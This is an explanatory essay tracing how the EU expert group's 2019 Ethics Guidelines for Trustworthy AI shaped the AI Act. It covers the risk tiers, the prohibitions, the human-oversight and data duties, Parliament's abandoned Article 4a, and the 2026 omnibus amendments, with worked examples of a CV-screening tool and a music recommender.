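# How the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI shaped the text of the AI Act

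## What did the expert group write, and what status did it have?

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to advise it on AI. On 8 April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* ("the Guidelines"), a voluntary framework centred on seven requirements. The EU's binding law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its preamble refers to the Guidelines by name. Scholars disagree about how much of the Act goes back to the group.

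### Mandate and members

In April 2018 the Commission had published an AI strategy that aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. It then asked the new group for two documents. The first was a set of ethics guidelines for the people and organisations that build, deploy and use AI, and the second was a set of policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and the member states.

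*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a detailed account by Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work at the Commission. The experts came from 28 countries, and 44% of them were women. They included academics in law, philosophy, computer science and engineering; representatives of consumer organisations, NGOs and trade unions; and people from industry, including Google and IBM (Engadget, *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems*, 2019). The Commission wanted companies in the group because they would be applying the guidelines voluntarily.

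The digital-rights organisation Access Now had a seat in the group through its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, but still complained in *Algorithmic accountability* that the group's make-up gave industry concerns outsized influence. By Smuha's account, the group's rules called for consensus, so no camp could impose its view, and divisions on the most contested points often did not follow the stakeholder groups. That is a fair reply to the charge that industry dictated the text, but a weaker one to the worry that industry could block what it opposed, since a consensus rule gives every camp something close to a veto.

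The group had six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it, a timetable that its members criticised. It met nine times, published the draft for comment on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 responses.

### How the Guidelines are built

The Guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete, starting with the idea of "trustworthy AI", which has three components. AI should be lawful, complying with all applicable law; ethical, respecting ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and socially, because well-meant systems can also do harm.

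The draft had only two components, the first of which combined law and ethics. Many commenters objected that this confused readers at best and at worst invited "ethics-washing", the practice of professing ethical principles to avoid binding rules. The group set up a small legal task force to go through the text in detail, and this review led to the separate "lawful" component.

Four ethical principles come below the three components: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and what it is for). The group drew them from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had a fifth, beneficence, or "do good", which the group later dropped. Smuha lists it among the points members disputed most.

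From the principles the group derived its requirements, ten in the draft and seven in the final version. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary page, and the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper of the same day as the Guidelines, explain what each one asks for in practice:

1. Human agency and oversight: a person can step in, whether by approving individual decisions ("human-in-the-loop"), by monitoring the system as it runs ("human-on-the-loop") or by deciding when to use it at all ("human-in-command").
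2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks and errors, and there is a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers deal with bias and mistakes in their data before they train a system on it, and document the data sets at every step.
4. Transparency: the system's decisions leave a record, and users know that they are dealing with a machine.
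5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: people with disabilities can use the system, and developers consult those whom it may affect.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on the environment, on future generations and on democratic processes such as elections.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer unjust harm have an accessible route to redress.

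The group meant these requirements to apply to every AI system in every sector, though how strictly would depend on context. The Commission gave the example that a program suggesting an unsuitable book is far less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and so needs less supervision. This approach already took degrees of risk into account, but the Act would instead reserve most of its detailed duties for listed high-risk uses.

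Requirements can also conflict. For example, checking a system for bias may require personal data that privacy rules protect. After commenters asked for help with such cases, the group added a section telling developers to reason about trade-offs openly and document them. The group also held that some rights, including human dignity, are absolute, and that a system "should not proceed in that form" where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

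The most concrete layer is an assessment list, which gives developers and deployers questions to ask themselves under each of the seven requirements. The group had hoped to test the list on a few use cases before releasing it but ran out of time, so it proposed a public pilot instead, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations commented through a survey, interviews and an online forum. In July 2020 the group issued the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), as a document and a prototype web tool. Organisations fill in ALTAI themselves, and no outside body checks their answers. The European Commission had extended the group's mandate by a year, and it ended with ALTAI and a paper applying the group's policy recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

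### Why the group left the law aside

The Guidelines offer guidance on only two of the three components, ethical and robust AI. The AI HLEG explained that it did not explicitly address lawful AI because it assumed that everyone concerned already observes the law. It had put this more strongly in the draft, calling compliance with fundamental rights and all applicable regulation a "primordial and underlying assumption". Another reason was that the group planned to deal with regulation in its second document, as it had announced in the draft.

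Access Now criticised this, writing that the Guidelines "entirely omit the legal component". The criticism has some merit, because assuming that people obey existing law does not settle whether that law is enough. The pilot soon produced evidence that it was not. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported a key finding from the feedback: existing legislation already reflected a number of the requirements, but in many economic sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

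Smuha defends the group on the narrower ground that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make binding rules. On this view, anyone who wanted binding rules should have complained to the Commission.

The Commission has around 700 active expert groups and is free to ignore any of them. It rarely responds to their reports with a formal policy paper (a "Communication"), which needs the agreement of the whole college of commissioners, but it issued one on the Guidelines the day they appeared. In it, the Commission supported the seven requirements, encouraged everyone to apply them, and called the group's work "valuable input for its policy-making". It also stated that the Guidelines created no new legal obligations. From then on, they were official advice with political backing. By August, when Smuha's article came out, the incoming Commission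 president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office.

### The recommendations of June 2019

The group published its second document, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the first. In the introduction, the group described the Guidelines as a first step that was "not enough" to bring Europe the benefits of trustworthy AI, and made 33 recommendations to the EU institutions and member states. Most concern money, skills, data and research, but the passages on law matter most for the later Act.

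The group favoured regulating AI in proportion to its risk. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary from a Dutch organisation whose founders helped to write the document, describes a "risk-based approach to new AI regulation". "Specifically risky AI" would face a stricter approach based on the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before the evidence of harm is conclusive. But the group wanted policymakers first to map and evaluate the EU laws that already applied to AI. According to *Two new developments from the EU high level working group on AI* (2019), on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the group suspected that data protection law was too rigid about researchers' access to public data and too lax in leaving non-personal data outside the rules on transparency.

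For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, the group went further and asked policymakers to consider a compulsory trustworthy-AI assessment and, as Smuha reports, obligations of traceability, auditability and oversight before use. Smuha reads this as a call to turn the Guidelines' requirements into binding regulation. That reading is sound up to a point, but the group only asked the institutions to "consider" and "explore" such duties and did not draft any.

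On particular practices the language was firmer, though not uniformly so:

- Scoring: the group called for a ban on what ALLAI renders as "AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals".
- Surveillance: governments should refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance. A pervasive AI surveillance system might tempt them, but, in the words that VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes, "this would be extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels".
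- Biometrics: they should likewise refrain from unjustified tracking, identification and profiling of people through biometric recognition.
- Disguised machines: the group wanted "mandatory self-identification", under which, as JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) quotes it, deployers would have to "disclose that in reality the system is non-human".
- Weapons: states should monitor and restrict the development of automated lethal weapons.

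Only the first of these is a flat prohibition. The words "disproportionate" and "unjustified" leave open which surveillance is justified. The group's position on scoring had hardened considerably in six months. In the December draft, the group had voiced concern about large-scale scoring by public authorities. For scoring in a limited field such as education, it had asked for a transparent procedure and ideally a chance to opt out.

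In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Hidvegi's organisation, Access Now, applauded the document's scoring ban and call for criteria for "red lines", but objected that the document's overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as quickly as possible. Hidvegi asked instead for "safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms".

### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the group's 52 members, attacked the Guidelines in the week they came out, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published in extracts under the title *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. By his account, members had worked on red lines, meaning uses of AI that nobody may pursue whatever the benefits, and the finished text reduced these to "critical concerns". He called the result "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague",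 and looked to the next Commission to draw the red lines.

The December draft supports part of this and helps to date it. It has a section headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", which covers identification without consent, covert AI systems, citizen scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and possible longer-term dangers. The softer label was therefore in place before the public consultation began, so the group must have dropped any stricter wording earlier, in its internal discussions. The AI HLEG acknowledged that its members "did not reach agreement" on how far these uses were a cause for concern, which made it unlikely that they would agree by consensus to prohibit them.

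Metzinger also complained that the Guidelines ignored long-term risks. But according to Smuha, members broadly accepted that such risks deserved study and disagreed on whether artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, was one of them. They argued about it until the last hour of the last meeting.

He also objected to the central concept, trustworthy AI, calling it "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that robust AI would help a dishonest company or government behave badly more effectively. He saw the whole narrative as a way of developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

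The group had met the philosophical half of this argument during the consultation, and had responded by adding a paragraph to the Guidelines explaining that trustworthiness concerns the whole setting of a system, including the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it. This removes the category mistake but does little about dishonest companies, which can still fill in a voluntary checklist. Smuha answers the charge of decoration by pointing to the second document, which gives advice on binding rules, and to the fact that every member signed the Guidelines although each had the right to attach a dissenting opinion. Metzinger also signed, and in the same article he called the text a compromise he was not proud of and "the best in the world on the subject".

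The June recommendations partly eased the dispute. The group now asked policymakers to explore binding regulation for the "critical concerns" it had listed in April. ALLAI counts defining red lines, in dialogue with stakeholders, among the group's main proposals, but the group left legislators to decide what those lines would be.

### How an EU law comes about

An expert group has no formal role in EU law-making. In nearly all fields, only the Commission may propose laws. It proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, in COM(2021) 206. A proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each settles its own position, Parliament by voting on amendments. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission in a "trilogue", usually behind closed doors, to agree on a single text. That text becomes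 law only when Parliament and the Council have each adopted it in identical wording. Outside advice can influence the text at any of these stages, and an amendment that one institution adopts can be dropped in the trilogue.

The articles of the finished law, together with any annexes, set out who must do what, by when, and the penalties for failing to do it. They follow a preamble of numbered paragraphs called recitals, which give the reasons for the rules. Courts use recitals when the wording of an article is unclear, but a recital creates no duty by itself, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Nilsson* case of 1998 that a preamble has no binding legal force. A company can therefore be fined for breaching a requirement from the Guidelines if it is in an article, but a requirement that appears only in a recital can at most influence how a judge reads an article.

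## Which of the group's requirements became legal duties?

The Act made human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency binding duties for high-risk AI systems, which are those in categories it lists as posing serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Fairness became mainly a set of rules about bias in data. The Commission made most of these decisions between February 2020 and April 2021, and acknowledged in writing that the group had played a part.

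### The White Paper

The European Commission set out its options for regulating AI in its White Paper of 19 February 2020. The White Paper repeats the group's seven requirements, then lists what the law might demand of high-risk applications. The list opens with the words "Taking into account the guidelines of the High Level Expert Group". It covers training data, record-keeping, the provision of information, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and special rules for remote biometric identification. Such systems recognise people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database.

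The list covers transparency, traceability and human oversight, where the pilot had revealed gaps in existing law. The Commission addressed non-discrimination through the rules on training data, under which the data would have to reflect gender, ethnicity and other relevant characteristics. It left most of privacy to existing data protection law and gave accountability and well-being no separate headings.

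The Commission's borrowing from the Guidelines is easiest to see in human oversight. In one of the Commission's examples, only a person may reject an application for social security benefits. The Guidelines call this "human-in-the-loop", though the Commission doesn't use the term. In another example, someone monitors a driverless car and can press a stop button, which the Guidelines call "human-on-the-loop".

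### What the Commission wrote about its sources

In the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal, the European Commission described the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG, piloted by more than 350 organisations". This is strong evidence of influence because the Commission drafted the requirements itself.

The remark about piloting is imprecise, because those organisations had tested a questionnaire rather than legal duties. The Commission also wrote that the requirements were largely consistent with international recommendations and that many diligent companies already met them. It saw the group's seven requirements as part of a "widespread and common approach" found in many ethics codes. Some of these duties might well have become law without the group, though probably in a different form.

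The Commission's *Impact assessment*, a study of the costs and alternatives, likewise dates the preparatory work from the group's creation in 2018. It considered, among other options, a law with mandatory requirements for every AI system, which would have matched the scope of the Guidelines. The Commission instead preferred duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest, mainly to hold down costs and avoid slowing the uptake of AI. It estimated in the memorandum that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. This choice removed more of what the Guidelines asked for than any later change of wording did. For example, the book-suggesting program from the Commission's 2019 example needed no supervision under the high-risk rules.

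In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, Thomas Burri describes "fuzzy ethics" passing into domestic law here without states first agreeing on binding rules through treaties or custom, the conventional route. The word "fuzzy" fits the Guidelines better than the proposal, which turns respect for human autonomy into concrete requirements, including a stop button.

### Where the risk tiers came from

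The proposal treats AI differently according to its use:

- It prohibits a short list of practices outright (Article 5).
- High-risk systems may go on sale only if they meet detailed requirements (Articles 8 to 15).
- Some systems, including chatbots and generators of "deep fakes", carry a duty of disclosure, whether or not they are also high-risk.
- For everything else, companies may adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

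The group had recommended regulation in proportion to risk in June 2019. That autumn, the German Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, also called for a risk-based scheme, with five levels running from no regulation to a complete ban. The European Commission's White Paper cited the German scheme, but only as a sign that member states might adopt their own rules. The White Paper itself proposed just two levels, high-risk and the rest, with a voluntary quality label for companies in the lower one. The 2021 proposal, with several levels and a ban at the top, looks more like the German model than like the White Paper, though the resemblance does not establish influence. The Commission attributed the high-risk requirements to the group, but not the tiers. Another possible explanation for the tiers is the public consultation, in which most respondents explicitly favoured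 a risk-based approach, according to the memorandum.

The influence of EU product-safety law is much better documented. The Commission wrote that it classified systems by their intended purpose "in line with existing product safety legislation", and that its checks followed the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for products such as toys and machinery. Under that system, a law states what a product must achieve, and standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to supply the technical detail. If a manufacturer follows those standards, authorities presume that the product meets the matching legal requirements. The manufacturer assesses the product before sale, in some cases with an independent "notified body", and attaches the CE mark. Market surveillance authorities can step in later if something is wrong.

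The Commission carried all of this over to AI. In the White Paper, a system was high-risk if both its sector and its use involved significant risk, so software for scheduling hospital appointments would normally not qualify. Under the proposal, AI is instead high-risk if it is in a product that already needs a third-party check or has a stand-alone use listed in Annex III. That list includes recruitment, which the White Paper had treated as always high-risk.

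Product law also influenced who bears which duties. The Guidelines addressed everyone who builds, deploys or uses AI, whereas most duties in the proposal fall on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. For most stand-alone systems, the provider also checks its own compliance, which the Commission justified by the shortage of auditing expertise. This resembles the group's self-assessment list, except that the provider must document the result and register the system, and under the final Act a breach can cost it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

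### The prohibitions and the group's requests

The group had asked for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. The Commission proposed banning only scoring done by or for public authorities, and only where the score led to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. The final Act extends the ban to private companies, but scoring that leads to neither kind of treatment remains legal.

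On biometric surveillance, the group had opposed only "unjustified" tracking and identification. The Commission proposed to ban the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to look for missing children and other victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain crimes punishable by at least three years in prison. A judge or an independent authority would have to authorise each use in advance, except in urgent cases. The final Act keeps this structure. It also bans scraping facial images indiscriminately to build databases and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring people's emotions at work or school.

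The proposal also bans systems that cause physical or psychological harm by manipulating people subliminally or by exploiting their age or disability. According to *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online reference page, the Guidelines treat manipulation and deception as threats to individual autonomy. The Commission did not credit the group for this ban, so a link between the Guidelines and the ban is plausible but undocumented.

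The group's call for machines to identify themselves became a duty of disclosure. Its request on lethal weapons was left out of the Act because the Commission excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Legislators have since added bans that did not come from the group, in response to "nudification" apps. The 2026 omnibus, an amending law that postpones and simplifies parts of the Act, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the date these bans start to apply.

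### The requirements side by side

The table compares the Guidelines' broad aims with the articles. Its oversight entry draws on the passage quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, and its robustness entry draws on the summary in the University of Edinburgh's *EU Guidelines for AI Systems*. In the proposal, "user" means the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer.

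| Subject | Guidelines, 2019 | Proposal, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Systems support human autonomy, and people can oversee them | Overseers "fully understand" the system's limits and can override or stop it | Overseers "properly understand" the relevant limits; measures depend on risk, autonomy and context | Oversight concerns a system's operation, no longer its wider effects on society |
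| Robustness (Article 15) | Resilient, secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fall-back plan | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; systems "shall be resilient" to errors | Systems are "as resilient as possible" to errors | Back-up plans are optional, and reproducibility is gone |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Developers deal with errors and bias before training, document data sets and protect privacy | Data are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | Data are "sufficiently representative" and error-free "to the best extent possible" | An absolute standard became one of best effort; privacy stays mostly in other laws |
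| Fairness, through data (Article 10) | Developers avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible and consult those affected | Providers examine data for possible biases | Providers must also prevent and mitigate biases that threaten health, safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | The law treats bias mainly as a fault in data; consultation stays voluntary |
| Transparency (Articles 11 to 13) | Decisions leave a record, and people affected can get an explanation | Documentation, automatic logs, and instructions that let users interpret the output | Much the same, for deployers | The main audience is the deployer, not the person affected |
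| Disclosure (Article 52, now 50) | People know that they are dealing with a machine | Providers ensure this unless it is obvious; users disclose deep fakes | Providers must also mark synthetic content in machine-readable form | The duty grew |
| Risk management (Article 9) | No separate requirement; developers document trade-offs and stop if none is ethically acceptable | Providers reduce risks until they judge the remainder acceptable | Covers only risks that design or information can reasonably reduce | A test of acceptable risk replaced one of ethics |

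The final Act's softer wording on data errors is easier to enforce than the proposal's. The proposal required data sets to be free of errors, but hardly any large data set is, so a literal reading would have put almost every provider in breach. On accessibility, the final Act is stricter than the proposal, which had left it to voluntary codes. Providers of high-risk systems must now meet the EU's existing accessibility rules.

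Article 14 is also stricter than the Guidelines in one respect. According to Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the group accepted that people might have little control over some systems if testing and governance were correspondingly stricter. Under the Act, people must be able to oversee every high-risk system effectively. Legislators did allow the means to vary, and the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

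### Example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a job and buys a tool that scores each CV and shows the recruiter only the 50 with the highest scores. The vendor trained the tool on records of past hires, most of whom were men.

The tool does badly by the standards of the Guidelines. Nobody reads 1,950 of the applications, although the group considered it central that people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. The vendor should have dealt with the imbalance in its data before training. Applicants should know that software is scoring them and be able to get an explanation they can understand. The employer should ensure the tool does not penalise people with disabilities, for instance for gaps in employment, and should consult the people affected. The Guidelines provide no sanction if the vendor and the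 employer ignore all this.

The tool is high-risk under the Act because Annex III includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Software that only converts CVs into a common format might be exempt as a "narrow procedural task", but a system that profiles applicants cannot be. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidance on such borderline cases was still a draft in July 2026.

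The vendor, as provider, must run a risk management process, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs, test the tool's accuracy and state the results in the instructions. It must look for bias in the hiring records and take steps against it. To find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants or ethnic minorities, it may need data on health or ethnicity, which data protection law restricts tightly. The Act permits providers of high-risk systems to use such data for bias checks where strictly necessary. The omnibus extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out. (The rule now stands in an "Article 4a", which has nothing to do with the Article 4a on general principles that Parliament adopted in 2023.)

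The employer, as deployer, must follow the tool's instructions, assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority, and tell applicants it is using the tool. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affected them.

The Act gives less protection than the Guidelines to the applicants whose 1,950 CVs went unread. Article 14 requires that a recruiter be able to disregard or override the scores, but not that anyone read an application before the employer rejects it. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. An applicant who wants to challenge a fully automated rejection must still rely on data protection law.

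Even a recruiter who reviews the scores may not be much of a safeguard. *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that both deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that a human will catch every error, and so trust the system too much. Article 14 of the proposal already covered part of this problem by requiring that overseers be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. But compliance is hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that inspectors can check documentation or accuracy against fixed standards, but effective human oversight is hard to assess with a checklist.

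### When the duties apply

Neither the vendor nor the employer has to meet these high-risk duties yet. The original Act would have applied the duties to stand-alone systems such as the CV tool from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later, but the omnibus postponed both dates.

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) dates the Council's final adoption to 29 June. The law is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

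The timetable is now as follows:

- The original prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025.
- The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. For generative systems already on the market by then, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for machine-readable marking.
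- The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, will apply from 2 December 2027.
- For high-risk AI embedded in products, Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028.

The legislators agreed to the delay mainly because harmonised standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems. Following the product-law model, the Commission had turned the group's aims into general requirements in 2021 and left the precise technical solutions largely to standards and providers, so companies faced a deadline without the detail they had expected.

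The omnibus also narrows the high-risk category for AI in products. An AI system now counts as a "safety component" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a feature that serves only convenience or performance does not qualify.

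## What happened to Parliament's plan to apply the principles to all AI systems?

The expert group intended its seven requirements to apply to every AI system, but the Commission's proposal made them binding mainly for high-risk ones. Parliament tried to extend them to the rest with a new Article 4a, headed "General principles applicable to all AI systems". A committee drafted it in September 2022, and the full Parliament adopted a weaker version in June 2023. Negotiators dropped the article in the trilogue, and most of its wording ended up in a recital.

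### The committee's version

Two committees, Internal Market and Civil Liberties, led Parliament's work on the AI Act. Other committees could propose amendments in an opinion, which the lead committees were free to ignore. Article 4a appears in Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* of 12 September 2022. Its rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat.

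The committee acknowledged its debt to the expert group in a recital it proposed to accompany the article. The recital opens with the words "Building on the seven key requirements" and lists seven items, but the committee added the protection of fundamental rights and left out accountability. The article itself has only six principles and also omits accountability.

Under paragraph 1, all operators "shall respect" the principles. In the final Act, as EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces it, "operator" covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The committee defined each principle in a sentence:

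- Human agency and oversight: AI serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and stays under appropriate human control.
- Technical robustness and safety: developers and users minimise unintended harm, and the system withstands faults and tampering.
- Privacy and data governance: operators obey existing privacy rules and use data of high quality.
- Transparency: people can trace and explain what the system does, know when they are dealing with AI, and learn about their rights.
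- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: operators include diverse people, promote equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, and avoid biases that the law already prohibits.
- Social and environmental well-being: AI is sustainable and benefits everyone, and operators monitor its long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy.

Paragraph 2 greatly weakened the obligation in paragraph 1. Providers and users of high-risk systems would comply with the principles by meeting Articles 8 to 15, the detailed requirements the Commission had already proposed. For all other systems, the committee "strongly encouraged" voluntary application through standards and codes of conduct. Paragraph 1 therefore required a company with a low-risk system to respect the principles, even though paragraph 2 made applying them optional. A court would probably have followed paragraph 2 because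 it was more specific.

Paragraph 3 would have required European standards bodies to treat the principles as "outcome-based objectives" when they wrote harmonised standards for high-risk systems.

### The plenary version

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the committee's opinion. In the negotiating position that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, Article 4a also covered "foundation models", the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on. Providers of these models would comply with Article 4a by meeting separate duties in Articles 28 to 28b.

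The six definitions stayed the same, but operators now only had to "make their best efforts" to follow the principles. For AI systems in general, Parliament listed several ways to do so, including the disclosure rules, standards and codes of conduct, and ended the list with the words "without creating new obligations under this Regulation".

Parliament had also removed the word "voluntary". The closing words of the new text make it hard to argue that it required more of low-risk providers than the committee's version did, even though a best-efforts duty is still a duty.

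Paragraph 3, by contrast, became stricter. The Commission and a new AI Office would have to write the principles into standardisation requests, the formal mandates under which the standards bodies work. This clear instruction to named institutions was probably the part of Article 4a with the most practical force.

### Example: a music recommender

Suppose a streaming service uses AI to choose each listener's next song. The system learned from past listening and rarely suggests women artists or songs in smaller languages. It is not high-risk under the Act, because music recommendation isn't on the list of high-risk uses and the software isn't part of a product that needs a safety check.

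A service that took Article 4a seriously would have examined the imbalance, because the fairness principle mentions gender equality and cultural diversity. It might have told listeners why it recommended a song and let them reset their profile. Under the well-being principle, it would have monitored whether years of automated suggestions narrow what people hear.

Suppose that the service did none of this and a regulator objected. The regulator could point to "best efforts" in paragraph 1. The company could reply that paragraph 2 rules out new obligations, and that it had no duty to examine its recommendations before Article 4a. That is a strong reply, and the article would probably have changed little for this company. Even the clause on harmonised standards would not have helped, since it covered only high-risk systems. At most, the Commission would have given the recommender's developers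 technical guidance that they could ignore.

The article could have mattered more for a high-risk system such as the CV-screening tool, because its provider will rely on standards for the details of its duties. If the standards bodies had been required to pursue explainability and human dignity as objectives, the standards might have given rejected applicants more than the articles alone do.

### Should general principles be binding?

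One argument for binding principles is that lists of regulated uses go out of date. The 2024 Act had no specific ban on "nudification" apps, for example, and legislators needed a new law in 2026 to add one. An enforceable duty to respect human dignity might have let authorities act earlier.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is also a precedent for making broad principles enforceable. It requires every organisation that handles personal data to follow principles such as fairness and transparency. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaches them up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

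The main argument against applying the principles to all AI systems is legal certainty. No provider of a music recommender could show that its product "benefits all human beings", and it would be unfair to fine a company for failing a test that nobody can apply. Cost is another argument, and it had weighed heavily with the Commission in 2021. Some of the principles would also have duplicated existing law, as is clear from the definitions of privacy and fairness.

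The objection about certainty is convincing for well-being but much less so for transparency. Telling people that they are talking to a machine is concrete enough that the Act requires it of chatbots, whatever their level of risk. Parliament could have made a few precise principles binding and left the rest as aspirations, but it put all six under the same weak wording.

Article 4a also left out accountability, the principle that does most to make the GDPR's other principles enforceable. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance, so a regulator can ask for evidence. Article 4a would not have required a company that claimed to have made its best efforts to keep any record of them.

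### How the article disappeared

The governments in the Council had adopted their position in December 2022, and it contained no general principles for all AI systems. Article 4a of their text dealt with general-purpose AI.

In a note of 24 November 2023, after four of the five political trilogues, the presidency of the Council of the EU set out the competing texts in columns. For Parliament's Article 4a, the Council's column is empty, and the column for the presidency's compromise proposals repeats Parliament's wording unchanged. The rows are marked in red, meaning that negotiators would update them after the fifth trilogue, once they had settled larger political questions.

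The layout is poor evidence that the presidency was ready to accept the article. The definition of "widespread infringement" has the same red marking, empty Council column and copied text, and it made it into the final Act. The presidency did not include Article 4a among the twelve topics it listed for political agreement. It explained at some length why a deal would need some form of fundamental rights impact assessment, another of Parliament's additions, but did not comment on the general principles.

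The last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. In a note of 26 January 2024, the presidency of the Council of the EU analysed the resulting compromise under 14 headings, none of which concerns Article 4a. Neither note gives a reason for dropping the article.

There are two plausible explanations for why Parliament gave up the article, though both are guesses. The article was an easy concession because it promised to create no new obligations. It would also have needed rewriting, because the negotiators had replaced Parliament's scheme for foundation models with different rules for "general-purpose AI models".

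### What the final Act has instead

After the December deal, negotiators spent January aligning the recitals with the agreed articles. The finished preamble refers to the Guidelines in three places.

Recital 7 concerns only high-risk systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Recital 7* page, the common rules for these systems "should also take into account" the Guidelines and an EU declaration on digital rights. The Commission's 2021 version of this passage mentioned neither. The consolidated draft of January 2024, published as the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), already includes the reference to the Guidelines.

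Recital 27 is much longer and covers AI in general. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 27* gives the full text, in which legislators recall that the group developed "seven non-binding ethical principles". The group had called them requirements and reserved "principles" for the four ethical ideas behind them. "Non-binding" accurately describes the Guidelines, but it is an odd description in an Act that makes several of the seven legally binding for high-risk systems. The drafters dealt with this by adding that the recital does not affect the Act's binding requirements.

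The recital lists all seven principles, restoring accountability. It introduces its definitions with "According to the guidelines of the AI HLEG", but their wording is almost exactly that of Article 4a. The drafters changed "shall be developed" to "are developed" and "users" to "deployers", and cut a few words. They defined every principle except accountability, presumably because Article 4a had no definition of it to copy. These similarities are strong textual evidence that the recital is what remains of Parliament's article, and they mean that the Act credits the group with sentences that Parliament wrote.

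Recital 27 ends with mild instructions. The principles should influence the design and use of AI models "when possible" and should "in any case" serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Standards bodies are now "encouraged to take into account, as appropriate" the principles, which Article 4a would have obliged them to pursue.

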